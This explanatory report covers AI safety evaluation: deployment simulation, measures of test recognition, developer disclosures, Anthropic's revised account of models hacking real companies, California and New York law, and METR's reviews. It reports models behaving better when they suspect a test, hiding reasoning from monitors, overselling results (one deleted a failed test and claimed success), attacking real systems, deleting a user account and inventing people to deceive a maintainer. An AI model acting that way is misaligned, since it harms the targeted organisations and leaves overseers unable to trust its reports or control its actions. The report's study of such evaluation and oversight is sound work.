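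The largest errors came mostly from the simulator. With a perfectly faithful simulator, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the simulator must account for at least an eightfold error in that category. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT users, a problem they say they have since fixed. The largest error was for a behaviour involving a browser tool, which fits this explanation because tools are hard to reproduce.

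OpenAI regards this as good news, because engineers can fix a simulator but can't stop users from changing. That optimism is reasonable when a chatbot replaces a similar one a few months later. But the study was unlikely to show a large change in users, because the product stayed much the same throughout.

For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than it did between models. A difference between two models' rates is therefore not necessarily due to the models. Changes to system prompts may explain part of the weekly variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of several months' worth.

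### How often models recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. This matters because a model that recognises tests can pass them without being safe. Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure test recognition in GPT-5.2.

A separate copy of GPT-5.2 first read finished transcripts and classified each as real traffic or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. It relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from students with assignments and people trying out what the model could do.

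A monitor then searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test. It found them in 26.8% of transcripts from tests of *scheming* (covertly pursuing its own aims), 1.2% from tests of cheating, and 0.018% of real conversations. Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, OpenAI's term for any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader would reward. It found metagaming in 62% of transcripts from the scheming tests, 76% from the cheating tests, and 0.12% of real conversations.

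The results depend heavily on the measure. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2's awareness was 100% by classification, 29% by metagaming and 0% by explicit statements. Pooling tests also affects the results. The 26.8% for scheming combines 15 tests, but nearly all of it comes from one large test about sabotaging safety evaluations. In eight of the others, the model never stated that it was in an alignment test.

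On all three measures, the simulation came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. But this comparison used GPT-5.2 to continue its own conversations. A new model might detect that it is being tested because it did not write the earlier replies. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 give some reassurance. When that model continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it wrote that it was in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in its real traffic.

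Newer models appear to think about tests much more than GPT-5.2, which is now old. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

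Anthropic has its own measure for the same model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internal state during an audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A transcript counts only if it scores at least 6, which requires a link between the model's awareness of a test and something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

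peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, looked only at behaviour. The experiment put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it made little difference (57% and 53%). The author calls the result very tentative, since it took a couple of days and tried one line that had seemed promising in earlier work.

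| Source | Model | What counts as awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | A separate copy, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% of ordinary tests; 5.38% of real traffic |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Written reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests; 0.018% of real traffic |
| AISI | Mythos 5.2, pre-release | The model considers whether it is in an evaluation | 96% of runs in one test |
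| cheema, from Anthropic's figures | Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness, linked to a choice | 43% of audit transcripts |
| peralice | Fable 5.2 | Behaviour changes when the prompt mentions a benchmark | Cheating falls from 34% to 7% |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they should not be read as a trend. GPT-5.2's near-100% measures an ability the model shows when asked, and a model can have that ability without ever using it. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 includes runs in which the model raised the question of whether it was being tested, whatever it concluded. Anthropic's 43% excludes every case in which the model recognised the test but did not change its behaviour, so it could be lower than AISI's figure even on identical transcripts. The two figures also come from different tests. Comparisons are safe only within one measure, such as Anthropic's rise from 36%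 to 43% between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and only if the same set of tests is used each time.

Only peralice's percentage shows how much better or worse a model behaves because it has recognised a test, and it covers a single environment. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of the size of this effect or even its direction.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents in OpenAI's safety tests with agents making similar decisions in production, when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models behaved worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought someone was watching. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For instance, a model might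 continue despite a warning because it thinks the warning is there to test its persistence.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the true objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a false one lowered it. This may also explain why peralice's line, which mentioned a benchmark and hinted that it measured behaviour, had such an effect on Fable 5.2. If the finding holds more widely, evaluators should worry less about whether a model suspects a test and more about what it thinks the test rewards.

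### Simulating an agent's tools

Conversations are easier to simulate than the work of a coding agent. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result depends on files, servers and other people's work at that moment. Evaluators can't recreate all of this, and they can't run an untested model on the live systems because it might do the damage they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had worked with Codex, and gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

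- the record of the original session, so that a repeated command gets the result it got the first time, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need the network;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw the shared beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Random guessing would select the simulated ending half the time. When the simulator had no extra help, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated ending in only 11.6% of cases, so the fakes were easy to spot. With all four kinds of help, the figure rose to 49.5%.

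As a further check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and got misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. They also replayed the sessions with GPT-5.5 before its internal release, and these replays predicted more misbehaviour in most categories.

A score of 49.5% means that this judge could not tell the difference, but another judge might. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The researchers tried to counter this by improving both the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds. They also used only sessions for which they had the complete code. The original record helps least when the new model departs from it, which is also when the new model is most likely to do something its predecessor never did.

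### Public conversations as a substitute

Deployment simulation needs private conversations that only the developer has, so outside researchers can't repeat the study and readers have to take the production rates on trust. OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post that the most informative evidence about a leading model is often available only to the company that built it.

The closest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the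 time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An error of 2.44 times is surprisingly good for old chats with long-retired models, but it is bigger than most of the differences between models that the study was trying to predict, so it would not settle a close comparison. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to identify deception. Without it, the average error for the deception-related categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, which could be chance. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so the researchers don't know whether the data works as well for other companies' models. They also did not test it on agents.

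Outsiders have begun to collect real sessions with coding agents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 sessions for the research organisation Transluce, using the public dataset SWE-chat and sessions from Transluce's own work. Agents severely oversold their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about another 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. This is evidence of how products behaved in actual use, though it arrives after release. These per-session rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figure of 0.26% for GPT-5.4 replies that misrepresented finished work, because a session contains many replies.

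### What a simulation leaves out

The 1.3 million conversations cover only part of how people use OpenAI's models. The study excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, along with Temporary Chats, Enterprise accounts, the API, Codex, staff use and any conversation with an attached file. Some of these exclusions protect privacy and others reflect technical limits, but together they remove most of the settings in which a model handles a company's documents or acts on its systems. A good forecast for consumer chat therefore gives little assurance about how an agent that a business has built on the API will behave, even if the underlying model is identical.

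The graders are language models too, and the same grader produces both the forecast and the "real" rate. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, but the grader also wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 good replies. The measured rate will be about 15 per 100,000 both before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are three times too high. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

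To detect deception, the graders also rely on the model writing down what it is doing. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, 凤凰网 reports, and OpenAI found that agents write much less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. If a new model deceived just as often but wrote less about it, the forecast and the later check could both wrongly show an improvement.

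New product features are a harder problem, because old conversations can't contain requests that nobody could make yet. If a chatbot gains the ability to send payments, last month's traffic won't include anyone asking it to pay a bill. OpenAI had a similar problem with a model built for long tasks. It paused the model's deployment after incidents in internal use, then used those failures to write tests it couldn't have written beforehand. Its principle was that a test should match the variety and length of real sessions.

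Finally, there are rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of a million is

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%*

About nine in ten simulations of that size would find nothing, yet a product with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. The researchers would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one, and the grader would then have to recognise it. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages in its own experiments.

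Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then adjusting the measured failure rate to account for this. If all the failures arose in 1% of traffic, a million conversations from that 1% would contain about ten failures, and dividing the measured rate by 100 would give the rate for the whole product. But the researchers would have to know in advance which 1% to sample. OpenAI still considers red-team tests necessary for dangers that a simulation is unlikely to reveal.

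## What developers publish about their tests

OpenAI could check its forecasts against real ChatGPT traffic because it holds the records. Nearly everyone else depends on what developers choose to publish: system cards, posts about incidents, and *risk reports*, in which a developer makes its case about how much danger its models pose. A single page of these documents may contain claims that deserve different levels of trust, such as a count taken from a log, a guess about what a safeguard would have done, and the company's opinion of its own conduct.

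### Four kinds of claim

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic published its first account of the hacking tests in which its models had attacked real companies. It wrote that the models had run without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring in these tests, which anyone with the settings and logs could confirm. It also wrote that its generally available models do have these safeguards. A customer can check part of the second claim by sending a request that the classifiers should block.

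Anthropic then predicted that the product's safeguards "would have blocked" the attacks. Checking this requires running the safeguards on the recorded attacks. Finally, Anthropic judged that faults in the harness and in its operations explained the incidents better than misaligned models did. No single measurement could confirm an overall judgement like that, so a reader has to examine the whole argument, including whether the company looked for evidence against it.

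| Kind of claim | Example | What would check it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the test | "The classifiers were off" | Settings, logs and transcripts of the runs | The developer, and outsiders with access to the records |
| Fact about the product | "Customers' requests pass through a classifier" | Trying the product; internal records for the parts users can't see | Customers, in part |
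| Prediction | "Our safeguards would have blocked this" | Running the safeguards on recorded attempts, then seeing what the model does after a block | Anyone with both the transcripts and the safeguards |
| Overall judgement | "The risk is low" | Reviewing the full argument and the evidence against it | Reviewers with broad access |

Some published claims are less certain than they look. In the July post, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems it reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic inferred this from what the model wrote while working, and later had to weaken the claim. It reads like a fact about the test because it appears among dates and run counts.

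Developers can also publish a prediction without having tested it. The July post describes no test of the safeguards. Anthropic tested them afterwards, and the prediction held for its cyber classifiers but only partly for Claude Code's auto mode.

### Results with and without the protections

Many disputes about predictions would be easier to settle if developers published test results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want both, because results without safeguards show how dangerous the model could be, and results with safeguards show how well its protections work.

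A 2025 review of what developers had published about seven AI systems found that most did not report test results both with and without mitigations. Some reported only one kind, and others reported neither. OpenAI did best. It published both kinds for its model o1 on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, but for o3, the model behind its Deep Research product, it had published only a "medium" risk rating and a promise of a system card. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous abilities, but it did not clearly define "low-refusal" and gave no results with mitigations in place. Google's card for Gemini 1.5 had only results with mitigations.

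The developers of downloadable models published less. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, Alibaba gave basic results for Qwen-2.5 with safeguards in place, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1. Results without safeguards matter most for models like these, because anyone who downloads one can try to train its refusals away.

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish both kinds of result for some dangers, such as GPT-6 Astra's ability to write exploits and Claude Opus 5's ability to run influence campaigns. They don't do so for every danger. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to get around obstacles, but OpenAI gives no result for that test with its product controls on.

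Publishing results with and without mitigations can still leave out something important, because "without mitigations" may mean without safety training or only without the outer classifiers. Suppose a helpful-only model completes 80% of dangerous tasks, the safety-trained model completes 30% with its classifiers off, and the full product completes 2%. A developer that publishes only the 80% and 2% figures is being truthful, but readers can't tell how many tasks the model would complete if someone got past the classifiers. The 30% figure measures this, and is probably the most useful of the three for anyone worried about jailbreaks.

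A reasonable objection to publishing everything is that detailed scores may show attackers which model to use and which of its defences is weakest. Bowen and colleagues allow for this by asking developers to disclose, at a minimum, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance. They suggest that developers consider publishing the raw scores as well. They also want government institutes to have access to models without mitigations, so that someone outside the company can check unpublished results.

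### The least a reader needs

A percentage from a safety test means little without the configuration that produced it. Seven details would let a reader judge most results:

| Detail | What the developer should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and whether it had safety training | Helpful-only and ordinary Astra got different scores on the same biology tests |
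| Prompt | The wording, or at least every limit it set | One added sentence about scope cut Astra's full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 |
| Tools | The harness, the tools, and the time allowed | Astra needed 29 hours for its first working attack on a browser |
| Network | The access intended and the access the model actually had | Anthropic's prompts ruled out internet access that existed |
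| Safeguards | Each one, on or off | An approval policy cut Sol's harmful outcomes in office tasks from 18.8% to 8.0% |
| Number of runs | How many, and whether they were independent | Nine clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 28% |
| Differences from the product | A separate answer for each product and interface | OpenAI's misalignment monitor does not cover every interface |

Developers already have nearly all of this information, because someone needed it to configure the test. A biology prompt may be too dangerous to publish word for word, but a developer can describe it. The last row takes the most work to fill in, and developers are best placed to do it because outsiders seldom know what surrounds a model in each product.

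Anthropic's July post does well by this standard. It names two of the three models and states that all three had their safety training. It gives the substance of the prompt, the state of the network, the missing safeguards, and the number of runs. It omits the list of tools and the full prompts. A reader could have worked out most of the configuration but would still have been misled about why the models behaved as they did.

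### How Anthropic revised its account

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, found the three incidents by the next day, and published a post about them a week after the review began. It called the post its "current understanding" and promised updates. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) repeated two of the post's main points: that Anthropic saw the incidents as more an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that only the newest of the three models had halted its attack.

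A month later, Anthropic still described a failure of operational security, but it now also named motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as alignment problems. In September, it published a much longer assessment that changed several parts of the July account.

| Subject | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four |
| Cause | Mainly the harness and operations | A configuration error, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
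| What the models believed | That real systems were part of a simulation, "arguably reasonably" | Mythos 5 and the research model tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real |
| Harm done by Opus 4.7 | It took credentials and reached a production database | It also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted a user account |
| The research model's decision to stop | Grounds for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, since the model kept attacking in most replays |
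| Safeguards | Those on public models "would have blocked" the behaviour | Cyber classifiers: three of three. Auto mode: two of three. An offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5 |

Anthropic acknowledged in September that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In follow-up questioning, the model's stated beliefs changed with how researchers asked about them. The researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, but in 27% when they described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted a small chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated.

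Opus 4.7's answers changed just as much. When the researchers asked whether it had permission to attack the real company, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given that permission, it said every time that its actions were not permitted. A model's explanation of its own behavior is evidence, but it depends heavily on the question, so a company that quotes one explanation is choosing among several the model could have given.

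The revision about the research model is also a warning against relying on a single run. In July, Anthropic noted that the most recent model was the only one to stop on its own. It thought this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The caution was right, because the run in which the model stopped turned out to be unusual. When Anthropic later replayed the model from the moment it had stopped, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time, and Opus 5 never did.

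The deleted account is different because the deletion was an action in the transcript and needed no interpretation. The July post does not mention it. Anthropic described the database access as the most serious impact it had found, and a reader relying on that description would have thought Opus 4.7 had only read and copied data.

Anthropic's first search, conducted by AI agents, missed the fourth incident because the agents overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. Preparing for outside review therefore improved the record before METR had reached any conclusion. The new case fits the July diagnosis better than some of the original three. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to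 abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept it running. It tried to give up seven more times, but it never questioned whether it had permission to break into the outside systems it attacked next.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic's search, which led Anthropic to warn organisations that had noticed nothing. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can dispute its interpretation of the worst case action by action. It has kept the other transcripts private to protect the affected organisations, so readers can't examine them in the same way. These include the one in which Opus 4.7 deleted the account.

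The September assessment also reports that Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, a fact no customer could have discovered. One version's training included exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a legitimate barrier makes a task impossible. The other's left them out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that removing the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, more training of this kind lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale.

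That decision directly affects how Mythos 5 behaves for customers, and Anthropic explained it only after the model had attacked strangers. The September post also has limits. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the evidence, and it warns against relying too much on any single rate. It describes the incidents as more severe cases of known problems and thinks they are unlikely in ordinary use. These are overall judgements, like the one Anthropic had just revised, though much more work now supports them.

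A company in Anthropic's position could publish the facts at once, because the victims needed to know quickly that someone had broken into their systems. It could leave open whether to call the incident misalignment, since nobody needed an answer to that within a week.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

California, where Anthropic wrote its July post, regulates some of what AI companies publish. The state's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most advanced models, and puts heavier duties on large ones. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, the dividing line is $500 million, and companies that make less have lighter reporting requirements.

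California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, danger thresholds, mitigations, outside assessments, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

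Every frontier developer must also publish a *transparency report* when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The required contents are mostly basic:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use

Large developers must also summarize in their report their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card can serve as the report.

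Little of this matches the seven details above. The section doesn't require developers to report the prompt, the tools, the network access, the number of runs, or whether the safeguards were on. A large developer could apparently summarise its results, meet the reporting duty, and leave readers unable to tell whether the results describe the product. The reporting duty is also tied to the model. Each company explains in its framework when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, and the section doesn't mention changes to system prompts or classifiers.

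The rule against misleading statements may partly fill the gap. Frontier developers must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Because the rule applies to misleading statements as well as false ones, it might cover an accurate test result that a company presents as though it described the product. It exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. The Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty, which was originally $10 million.

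Anthropic's July post would probably not violate this rule. It concerned break-ins, while SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which Fortune (2026) summarises as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic also labelled its view provisional and corrected it within weeks. The rule would apply much more clearly to a statement that a model's catastrophic risk is low.

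A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the rule encourages companies to say less in interviews and blog posts, because a company that says nothing can't mislead anyone. The law limits this incentive by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their assessments, but they can still keep those summaries short and avoid volunteering anything else, such as a detailed incident post.

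SB 53 might not have required Anthropic to write its post. According to the same summary of the law, the duty to report incidents to the state covers catastrophes, theft or alteration of a model's files, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deceptive behaviour that increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company's database without injuring anyone doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories.

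Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

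In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework, which the law had just made binding. The accusation illustrates a weakness in the law's design, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one that critics can test the company against.

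*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law's general approach. Because companies know most about their models, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. The report also recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but both recommendations would increase scrutiny of AI companies.

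According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act requires a transparency report with the same basic contents as California's and prohibits false or misleading statements.

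The act also treats deception in some tests differently from deception elsewhere. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This is sensible, since otherwise every successful test for deception would create a report. The exclusion might not cover deception in an ordinary hacking test, which isn't designed to elicit it. The Mythos 5 agent that invented people to fool an open-source maintainer would not meet this part of the definition, because it covers only deception of the developer.

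Europe relies more on reports to the regulator. Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of its most advanced models, but publishes a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The regulator may learn much more about a test's configuration than customers do. The code is a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines for companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request from the Commission. California's rule, by contrast, also protects people who have only the public statement.

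### The lawsuits over OpenAI's safety claims

State attorneys general have also turned to older consumer-protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In its complaint, the office relies on its power to enforce Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

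Some of the disputed statements are factual claims about the product. PPC Land quotes a LinkedIn advertisement telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" are built into ChatGPT. Tests of teenagers' accounts could show whether that was true. The state also cites a study that found errors or misrepresentations in about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events. The study may support the state's argument that ChatGPT is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the teen protections were on.

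On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, mostly over the company's tests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but alleges that it deliberately leaves them out during training and experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold the models. The state calls those assurances misleading and says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

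OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The incidents at Anthropic and Meta give his first point some support, but they don't settle whether OpenAI described its own oversight accurately.

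Much of that question is about facts that can be checked in records of the tests. OpenAI has already disclosed that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that staff let an earlier run continue after an alert. A court would have to compare those facts with the exact wording of OpenAI's assurances and what OpenAI knew when it gave them.

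The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure needs the same scrutiny as a developer's own numbers. The incidents could be serious break-ins or mostly brief lapses, because "losing control" isn't defined, and their rate can't be calculated without the total number of runs. The state says it can't fill in the details because OpenAI has refused to provide them and has answered its subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

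## Outside investigations and reviews

Some AI companies have voluntarily shown a few outside researchers the kind of testing records that California says OpenAI refused to hand over. Most of these researchers work for METR, the nonprofit that agreed to investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents. What they could establish varied with their access, which has ranged from a copy of one confidential report to eleven weeks of work inside a company.

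### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the danger from its models is low, and it removes some passages before publishing the reports. METR has read the full versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the danger of *sabotage* by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help bring about a later catastrophe. For the review, which took about ten weeks, METR saw the full report, a critique of it by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests.

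METR also sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions its own conclusions would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that training had never directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. If it had, reasoning that didn't mention misbehaviour might mean only that the model had learned to leave it out.

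Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public version could not have caught this mistake, but METR did by asking for details, without seeing the training data. This method works only if the company investigates properly and answers honestly.

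METR tried to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power went into each model.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests, or to hide bad aims, without writing anything down. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the earlier draft.

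In early 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) read five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed with the report's conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

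At the time, Anthropic had not discovered the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement was accurate because it referred to public use. But a reviewer who treats the absence of known incidents as evidence is relying on someone having looked for them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

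Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the confidential report alone. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That conclusion may not apply to the next model if it is more capable. They gave less weight to the models' training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

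Jurkovic and colleagues read a confidential document containing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But without the underlying records, they could not tell whether the examples were typical.

### Six days with OpenAI's records

After the Hugging Face attack, METR said an independent investigation of such an incident should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned and whether they deceived anyone, according to The Decoder. METR also wanted investigators to trace the behaviour back to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

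OpenAI let Greenblatt, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They had agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, which covered most of the first part of METR's list and none of the second. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI's belief that its production safeguards would have stopped the attack. The investigators thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

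OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of a break-in. This method was likely to overrepresent agents that took part in the break-in. When the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. Excluding duplicates, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

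The investigators used both collections to check whether their transcripts were complete. They took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. OpenAI had supplied both collections, but it could have hidden an agent from this check only by removing the agent from both.

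They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. They therefore could not do the kind of replay from which Anthropic later learned a lot about Mythos 5.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

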